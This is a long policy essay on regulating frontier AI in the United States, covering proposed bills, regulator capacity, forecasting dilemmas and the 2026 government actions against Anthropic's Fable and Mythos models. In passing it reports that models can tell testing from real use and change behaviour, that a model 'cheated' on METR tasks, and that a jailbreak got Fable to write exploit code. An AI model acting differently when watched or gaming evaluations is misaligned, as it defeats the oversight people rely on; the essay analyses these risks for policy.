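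President Trump could veto any of these bills. Democrats won control of both houses in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### When the industry drafts the rules

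Anthropic published an "Advanced AI Framework" in June 2026 and later gave members of Congress a private draft bill based on it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft. The framework covers developers of very large models if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under the draft, these developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular outside evaluation. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

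Under the draft, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over the model. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluators' independence, according to Tom's Hardware.

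Proposals like this make people worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits Anthropic for a test that courts can enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. A comparison with the SAFE AI Act supports the warning, since the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous and would not override stronger state laws.

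Capture can also work in the opposite direction, with large companies favouring strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. OpenAI invited this suspicion in 2023 by openly advocating licensing for powerful models. A compliance bill of $50 million a year would take a tenth of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in sales, but less than a thousandth of Anthropic's. However, a newcomer that wants to train frontier models already needs tens of billions of dollars for computing, so the cost of compliance would hardly be the barrier. The thresholds protect most smaller companies entirely. They may even protect too many, because a laboratory with billions in investment but no sales would avoid California's heaviest duties, although Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would cover it.

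Amodei's own proposals have become stricter. In November he set out five principles for legislation:

- Developers assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release, and publicly report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for national security dangers.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with about the same access as employees.
- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones.
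- Authorities can block training or use if a model's abilities outgrow the safeguards.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, adds that states could set stricter rules and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied. The 60 to 90 days are far longer than the 14 that Anthropic is trying voluntarily. A purely self-serving company would be unlikely to propose all this, though Anthropic could gain if the rules slowed its rivals just as much. The safest response to regulatory capture is probably to consider companies' ideas but let people with no stake in the industry set the thresholds, penalties and exemptions, because these determine how much the rest of a law achieves.

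### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think regulating superintelligence isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that in September they announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying it, and that Casar repeated the call after Amodei's November essay. Offenders would face a 20-year prison sentence, according to Tom's Hardware.

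Under a ban, unlike licensing, no official has to decide whether a particular superintelligent model is safe enough, and companies cannot wear down a regulator one release at a time. But somebody still has to decide which models are superintelligent. The bill's summary, as WLRN quotes it, covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems capable of dominating people. The first part of that definition is much broader than Bostrom's, so the bill would apparently forbid AGI too.

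The definition could also be too narrow. A company whose model automated AI research could argue that the model did not match human performance in general. Prosecutors would have to prove otherwise, perhaps after the model had helped to build its successor. A ban would therefore need many of the same tools as licensing, including tests during development and disclosure of training plans.

### Can officials know enough?

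All of these proposals rely on officials who understand the technology. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. Universities and governments cannot match the salaries. A legal duty to have a model checked achieves little if the only people able to check it work for its developer.

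Britain shows that this problem can be reduced. The UK AI Security Institute has nearly six times the funding of CAISI and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Transformer considers CAISI's staff some of the best technical experts in Washington, so the difference is probably due more to money and authority than to ability. No developer is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, but new powers would achieve little without more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise says of a licensing plan that the requirement can be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out.

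A well-staffed agency would still depend on companies for information. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's autumn assessment because that evidence could help competitors. A regulator with legal powers could see the full version in confidence, as drug regulators see trade secrets. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would grant broad powers of this kind. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But a government office holding several companies' weights would be an extremely attractive target for spies. Evaluators could avoid making another copy by examining the weights on the company's own machines.

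The company itself may not know some of what a regulator needs to know. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. Giving regulators more legal access cannot solve that. A regulator could put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a model nobody can explain stays off the market. Drug regulators do something similar, but clinical trials can show whether a medicine works even when nobody knows why. There is no equally trusted test of whether an AI model will behave in rare but catastrophic ways.

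### Beyond the regulator's reach

Developers might move to escape strict rules. Wiblin argues that they could not leave California quickly, because moving all their researchers would take longer than the few months in which he thinks the most important decisions will be made. California can also, within limits, regulate companies that do business there, wherever their offices are. The EU applies the same principle to models offered in Europe, even if they were trained elsewhere. This gives the governments of large markets considerable power over companies that want customers there, but much less over a company that keeps its best model for internal research.

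Open-weight models are harder to control. A stop order cannot reach copies that other people have downloaded, so regulators have to act before the weights are public. A rule that developers must always be able to shut down their most capable models would, read literally, forbid them to release those models' weights. Supporters of open models would object that this gives control to a few large companies and prevents outside researchers from examining the models freely.

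Foreign developers can ignore American licensing rules if they don't need American customers. Amodei wants to slow Chinese developers by blocking exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off their remote access to data centres. But these controls only limit a rival's computing power and don't make the rival use it more carefully. Governments have even weaker options once a foreign developer has published a model's weights. The China FIREWALL Act, another bill introduced in autumn 2026, would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices, but criminals could still download them. Testing American frontier models can still help defenders anticipate what these downloadable models may be able to do later.

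## Why is it hard to write rules for systems that cannot be forecast?

A law that Congress passes next year will mostly apply to models that nobody has built yet. Forecasters disagree about what those models will be able to do, and some expect particular abilities to arrive decades later than others do. If legislators wait for the forecasters to agree, the technology may by then be too important to restrict.

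### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Cars were one of his examples. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Governments learned about exhaust fumes later, after millions of people had moved to places they could only reach by car.

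AI shows signs of the same entrenchment. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts, and President Trump sees the industry as driving the American stock market, AP reports. A rule that would have inconvenienced a few laboratories in 2022 could now reduce the value of many people's savings.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a related problem the "evidence dilemma". As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises it, waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting on too little carries its own risks. In Collingridge's account, the knowledge arrives too late to be of much use. With AI, it may also be out of date when it arrives. For example, the randomised trial of novices in biology laboratories tested the models of mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time its results appeared.

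### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can restrict a system that would have been harmless, or leave alone a system that does serious damage. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators were too cautious about nuclear power. They think regulatory barriers kept it expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. Regulators were not cautious enough about leaded petrol, which American drivers used for decades after doctors had warned about lead poisoning.

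Suppose a regulator is weighing these errors for an AI system that might be dangerous. If it is, it will do $500 billion of damage. A strict rule would prevent four-fifths of that damage, but it would cost society $20 billion in delayed benefits whether or not the system is dangerous.

| | System is harmless | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | No cost | $500 billion |
| Strict rule | $20 billion | $120 billion |

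The better choice depends on how likely the danger is.

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Expected cost with no rule | Expected cost with the rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $21 billion | No rule |
| 5% | $25 billion | $25 billion | Equal |
| 10% | $50 billion | $30 billion | Strict rule |
| 30% | $150 billion | $50 billion | Strict rule |

Two officials who agree about every cost in this example will still disagree about the rule if one puts the probability of the danger at 2% and the other at 10%. Real disagreements about AI are much wider than that. A regulator might reasonably act against a danger that will probably never appear, because in this example a needless rule wastes $20 billion, while the lack of a needed one costs an extra $380 billion.

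### When waiting pays

The regulator's third choice is to find out more before deciding. Suppose the chance of danger is 10%, and a year of study would show for certain whether the system is dangerous. If the regulator waits and imposes the rule only if the study finds a danger, the expected cost is 10% of $120 billion, or $12 billion. Imposing the rule at once would cost $30 billion. The information is therefore worth $18 billion, because nine times out of ten society avoids a needless rule.

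That calculation assumes that no damage happens during the year. If a dangerous system were certain to do its damage before the study ended, waiting would cost an expected $50 billion, the same as never regulating. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a dangerous system doing its damage first is below about 47%. If the regulator already thought the system 40% likely to be dangerous, that threshold would fall to 8%.

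House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN. By the reasoning above, that is good advice only if Congress will learn something by waiting and nothing irreversible is likely to happen first. A country can eventually recover from $500 billion of damage, but nobody can use new information after a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that irreversible choices deserve extra caution when better information is expected. A government that leaves a valley alone can still dam it later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. Waiting may therefore be right even if present evidence slightly favors the dam.

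Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, like building the dam, because nobody can recall the copies. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports temporarily holding back the release while officials study the model, rather than delaying regulation. Winter and Bullock reply, in effect, that laws are hard to reverse too, since regulatory systems tend to outlast the reasons for them. They are right that this is a drawback, but Congress can repeal a bad law, even if it does so slowly.

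### Why precise rules go out of date

Even a regulator that acts at the right moment has to define what the rule covers. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to address home copying of digital music. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

Many AI laws define their scope by training compute, which a developer can calculate before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, well below California's threshold. Computing is also getting cheaper, so more companies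 can afford to exceed the threshold with models that are no longer unusual. A fixed threshold would then miss some dangerous models and cover a growing number of ordinary ones.

Cost thresholds have the same weakness. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1, one of the best reasoning models of its day. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the true gap was smaller, but still large enough to make the threshold look badly dated.

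A model can also gain abilities after its original training. The bill summarized in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) partly deals with this by counting any later "substantial modification" towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. This covers a developer that keeps training an old model. It less clearly covers a developer that gives the model better tools or lets it reason for an hour instead of a minute, since neither requires more training.

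Regulators could instead test what a model can do and base the rule on the result. Tests also become outdated, because they can't distinguish a good model from a much better one once both get nearly everything right. METR's time-horizon tasks, for example, no longer measure the strongest models reliably. If a law applied to models with a time horizon over 40 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how METR counted the model's cheating.

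A model that recognises a test is a harder problem. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press release carried by AAP, warns that models can tell testing from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. In the 2010s, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could charge people, but an AI model may learn this behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

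### Eighteen months

Legislation is slow even when lawmakers want to act quickly. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their draft text on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Most of its measures, apart from the emergency powers, would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

METR's three estimates of how quickly time horizons double give a sense of how long that is. Eighteen months is about 548 days, so at a doubling time of 130.8 days the horizon would grow by a factor of:

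2^(548 ÷ 130.8) ≈ 18

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Horizon after 18 months, starting from 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | About 7 times | 111 hours, or two-thirds of a working month |
| 130.8 days | About 18 times | 292 hours, or nearly two working months |
| 88.6 days | About 73 times | 1,165 hours, or seven working months |

These figures assume that the trend continues, which it may not. But even if the doubling time lengthened to a year, the horizon would nearly triple before most of the law applied. The starting point of 16 hours is also probably too low, because METR measured it in March 2026 and the bill has not yet passed.

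Passing the SAFE AI Act could take a long time. Saxena reports that eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 has to start again. If the Act took a year to pass and another 18 months to take effect, the horizon would grow about 126-fold in that time at the middle rate.

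The delay would give the government time to hire evaluators and write standards for them to apply, but some duties need much less preparation. Developers already write safety frameworks and risk reports, so a law could require them to send these to the government within weeks and keep the 18-month delay for rules that depend on new standards. Otherwise, officials might be able to halt a dangerous model long before they had anyone inside the companies who could identify it.

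### Rules that wait for a trigger

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky proposed a way to write rules without forecasting dates. An if-then commitment names a capability and the safeguards it would require. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure users can't easily get that help.

People who disagree about the future can agree to such a rule. Someone who thinks the capability is twenty years away expects the rule to impose almost no burden until then, while someone who expects it next year gets protection in time. In the decision table above, this is like agreeing to impose the strict rule only if the danger turns out to be real.

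An if-then commitment takes effect only when somebody notices that its condition has been met, so it depends on tests. Models may already score near the maximum on those tests, or may recognise that they are being tested. A statement that AAP published with the International AI Safety Report welcomes if-then commitments but calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

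Triggers also need a safety margin. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and developers test for it every four months. If a model scores just below the trigger at one test, its successor could reach nearly twice that level by the next, so the trigger should be at about half the dangerous level. The less reliable the test, the larger the margin has to be, and the more often the rule will hold back harmless models. The regulator still has to choose between the same two errors as before, but with much better evidence than a forecast.

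If-then commitments also need someone to enforce them. Anthropic's original promise to pause was an if-then commitment, and the company removed it in 2026. A company could not drop a statutory duty on its own, which is a good reason to put such commitments into law.

### Companies, expiry dates and regulators who can edit

Regulators can also keep a rule current by attaching it to the company instead of the model. Winter and Bullock point out that the EU's AI Act regulates models, and that it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with a full set of duties. A rule for companies avoids that question. It can also cover a small, efficient model that falls below the compute threshold, if a large developer built it.

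The FRONTIER Act combines both methods. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and stricter duties depend on how much it and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. The spending test covers a rich laboratory even if it has no sales. But a newcomer that found a much more efficient training method could stay below the compute threshold and fall outside the Act altogether.

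That gap would matter a great deal if a newcomer reached a dangerous ability before anyone else, but less if newcomers mostly copied the leaders, because officials would already have seen similar abilities in the leaders' models.

Expiry clauses are supposed to make legislators reconsider rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that under the broad bill drafted in June, the transparency and auditing duties and the freeze on state laws would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call reports that the authority of CAISI, the centre that would enforce the duties, would also end after three years. In *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball had proposed a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules.

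An expiry date makes sense for a restriction that may prove needless, but it is risky for duties that produce information, because Congress may fail to renew them for reasons unrelated to AI. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A three-year term could also make it hard for an agency to recruit experts from better-paid jobs. A compulsory review would force the same discussion but keep the duties in place if Congress did nothing.

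Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency define which models count as "frontier" and update the definition as the technology changes. Earlier versions of SB 1047 took a similar approach, but legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure small companies that the law would never apply to them. A start-up can plan around a number in a statute more easily than around an agency's next decision. The U.S. Supreme Court has also limited how much rule-making Congress can delegate to agencies.

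### Building the capacity first

Winter and Bullock's larger proposal, which they call "radical optionality", is that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend heavily on preparing to regulate. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that the ability to do so takes years to build. Their programme includes:

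- reports from developers to government, followed by independent audits
- legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if no one has broken a law
- more government testing, with the staff to do it
- a reserve of private-sector experts whom officials can call on in an emergency
- better protection of model weights against theft

These measures would place little burden on the industry. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The protection for employees would fill a gap, because California's SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who discovered a danger by accident might not be covered.

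Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost many times over. They make a convincing case for the money but say little about priorities. The same few hundred specialists could test models, secure weights or write standards, but they couldn't do all three at once, whatever the budget.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers a better way to choose. A government would imagine a wide range of AI crises and list what it would need in each, then favour whatever would help in many of them or protect cheaply against the worst. A team that can examine a dangerous model securely would be useful after a cyberattack, a biological threat or a loss of control, whereas a stockpile of one vaccine would be useful in very few cases. Officials would agree on signposts in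 advance and revisit the choice whenever events reached one.

Radical optionality lacks such signposts. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger rules may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing, but they don't define when that would be. Three months after they published the essay in April 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in November METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Supporters of stronger rules could say that the time for preparation had ended, but without a trigger agreed in advance, opponents can always say that it is too early.

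*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), which concerns governments' own use of AI, likewise rejects both waiting for certainty and rushing ahead under political pressure. It argues that public institutions can't depend on one forecast of progress to 2030. Combining Winter and Bullock's programme with if-then rules would meet the need to plan without a single forecast better than either alone, because the new staff could run the tests that the rules depend on.

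### Preparing for the harm itself

Narayanan and Kapoor would put less effort into controlling models and more into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that restricting powerful AI to a few licensed developers would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper. It would also make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those few developers and have little defence if one failed. Resilience measures include fixing vulnerable software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping hospitals able to work without their computers. Most of these are useful even if AI progress stalls.

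In the invented example, suppose such measures cut the damage from a dangerous system from $500 billion to $200 billion, and that the strict rule would still prevent four-fifths of the remaining damage. The rule would then be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 12.5%, instead of 5%, so a well-prepared society could reasonably leave more systems alone.

Resilience works best against limited, repeated harms, because people can learn from each one. It is weaker against a one-time catastrophe, and defences can take as long to build as regulations, as the slow replacement of the US government's encryption shows. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that drastic controls would do a lot of damage if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. This objection is strongest against a permanent ban or a state monopoly, and much weaker against incident reporting and government testing. They themselves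 want more transparency and more technical expertise in government.

### Powers for the unexpected

An emergency power lets officials respond to a danger that nobody predicted, but it is hard to decide how immediate the danger must be before they can use it. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the power in the SAFE AI Act as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and promises due process. By the time a danger is clearly immediate, officials may have too little time to act. If Congress loosened the wording so that they could step in sooner, they could also stop a model on much weaker evidence, or because they disliked its developer.

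This worry led Winter and Bullock to leave broader emergency powers out of their programme. They cite the administration's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials misused powers meant for use against foreign adversaries or in wartime. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need to cut a developer out of military supply chains or force it to change a model.

Their main safeguard against overzealous agencies is supervision by elected politicians, including the White House. That would help against an official who exceeded instructions, but not against one who was following the White House's orders. Courts and automatic time limits are better protection in that case. When a federal judge issues an emergency restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could put the same limit on an order to halt a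 model. Officials could still act within hours, but they would have two weeks to persuade a judge that the danger was real.

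## What happened when the US government stepped in during 2026?

In 2026 the Trump administration acted without waiting for Congress to write emergency powers or set limits on them. It excluded Anthropic from military work, set up a voluntary review of new models, caused two of Anthropic's models to go offline and had OpenAI hold back one of its models. It used procurement and export laws, and in some cases only a request.

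### The Pentagon and two refused uses

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful use". On 27 February President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

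Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows a department to exclude products that someone might sabotage or manipulate. He found that Claude posed a significant risk and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. It also designated Anthropic a risk under a second, narrower statute.

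Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation made under the narrower statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She held that the statute did not cover a company enforcing its contract's limits in good faith. She also found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

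On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The main evidence was Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority held that building in these restrictions counts as manipulating a product under the 2018 Act, even without a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as finding "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the Act treats a contractor's honest and open restrictions as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

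The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models in June, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a *Financial Times* article reprinted in The Irish Times. The 180 days had not run out, but three months of continued use makes the risk look less urgent than Hegseth had claimed.

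Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could probably use the majority's reasoning against any supplier whose refusals it disliked. Any customer can stop buying a product, but the 2018 Act also lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using the product in their Pentagon work.

### A review without a licence

The White House began to influence releases before it had any formal process. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that by 1 May the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Officials worried that the model might reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. They had no specific authority to block wider access, so Anthropic could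 in theory have refused. The request complicates Amodei's account of holding Mythos back, because the government wanted Anthropic to do so for at least part of that time.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. He signed a weaker version in private on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

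1. The government develops classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days in the order run up to a model's release to partners, which comes before public release, though some reports describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no time limit for the stage between the two releases, and the government later held up an OpenAI model at that stage.

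The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a system without a statute authorising it. Another clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to hold officials to the 30 days.

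The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new money and leaves "covered frontier model" for officials to define. It also warns that a voluntary review could miss important models if a major developer declined to take part. The definition depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or automate AI research, would not be covered unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

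### Nineteen days without Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
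| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 or 12 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discusses his concerns with officials |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a Commerce Department letter that bars all foreign nationals from both models, and disables them for everyone |
| 15 June | Talks end without a deal |
| 23 June | Another company, Legion Legaltech, sues the government over the directive |
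| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The Irish Times cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to comply. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it cut off Americans too because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

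Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic first. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Jassy then called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the Thursday to warn him about Anthropic's models, but the Irish Times says they spoke on the Friday and suggests that he was concerned about frontier models in general. Amazon would not discuss the details. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a shutdown and may not have wanted one.

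Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said it came from the government's evaluation of the risks, but he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the 2026 letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

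The government's export-control power probably did not cover access to Fable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if somebody "releases" the technology or its source code. Fable's users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce's rules have treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these controls.

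Commerce could argue that access to a model counts as an export because a rival can collect huge numbers of its answers and use them to train a copy, a practice called distillation. But the rules for exports inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By analogy, the possibility of distillation would not make access an export. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself covered foreigners from every country.

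The letter gave no specific reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the government's evidence as purely verbal. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's method had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, could write the same exploit code.

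Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat them using models already on sale. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. The government could still have reasonably worried that a minor failure of Fable's safeguards might be a sign that somebody would find a worse one, since Fable contained the same model as Mythos 5. Officials published no evidence that this was likely.

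Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible, released Fable anyway, and at first refused to treat Amazon's finding as a real problem. They had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix the jailbreak and had withdrawn the organisation's access without being threatened.

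Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. People close to the matter told the *Financial Times* that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved the model days before its launch. If so, one part of the department approved the model and another effectively shut it down within a week. Kessler said that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter because no review was required. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre.

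**The terms of return.** Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more of customers' harmless programming requests, to protect against something that weaker models can already do. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power to test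 them.

Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low for what it adds to existing tools. With an agreed scale, Commerce and Anthropic could have discussed how severe the jailbreak was in specific terms, rather than whether Anthropic was taking the problem seriously.

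**The chance of appeal.** Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion Legaltech's lawsuit challenged the idea that access to a model is an export, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In the Pentagon dispute, 206 days passed between Hegseth's decision and the appeals court's ruling. At that pace, a ruling on the Fable directive would have come in early January 2027. A judge can suspend an order much sooner in an emergency, but a company losing customers every day may still prefer to accept the government's terms.

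### Do releases now need approval?

In the next case, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, though it had planned to open the model to everyone. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to press reports quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

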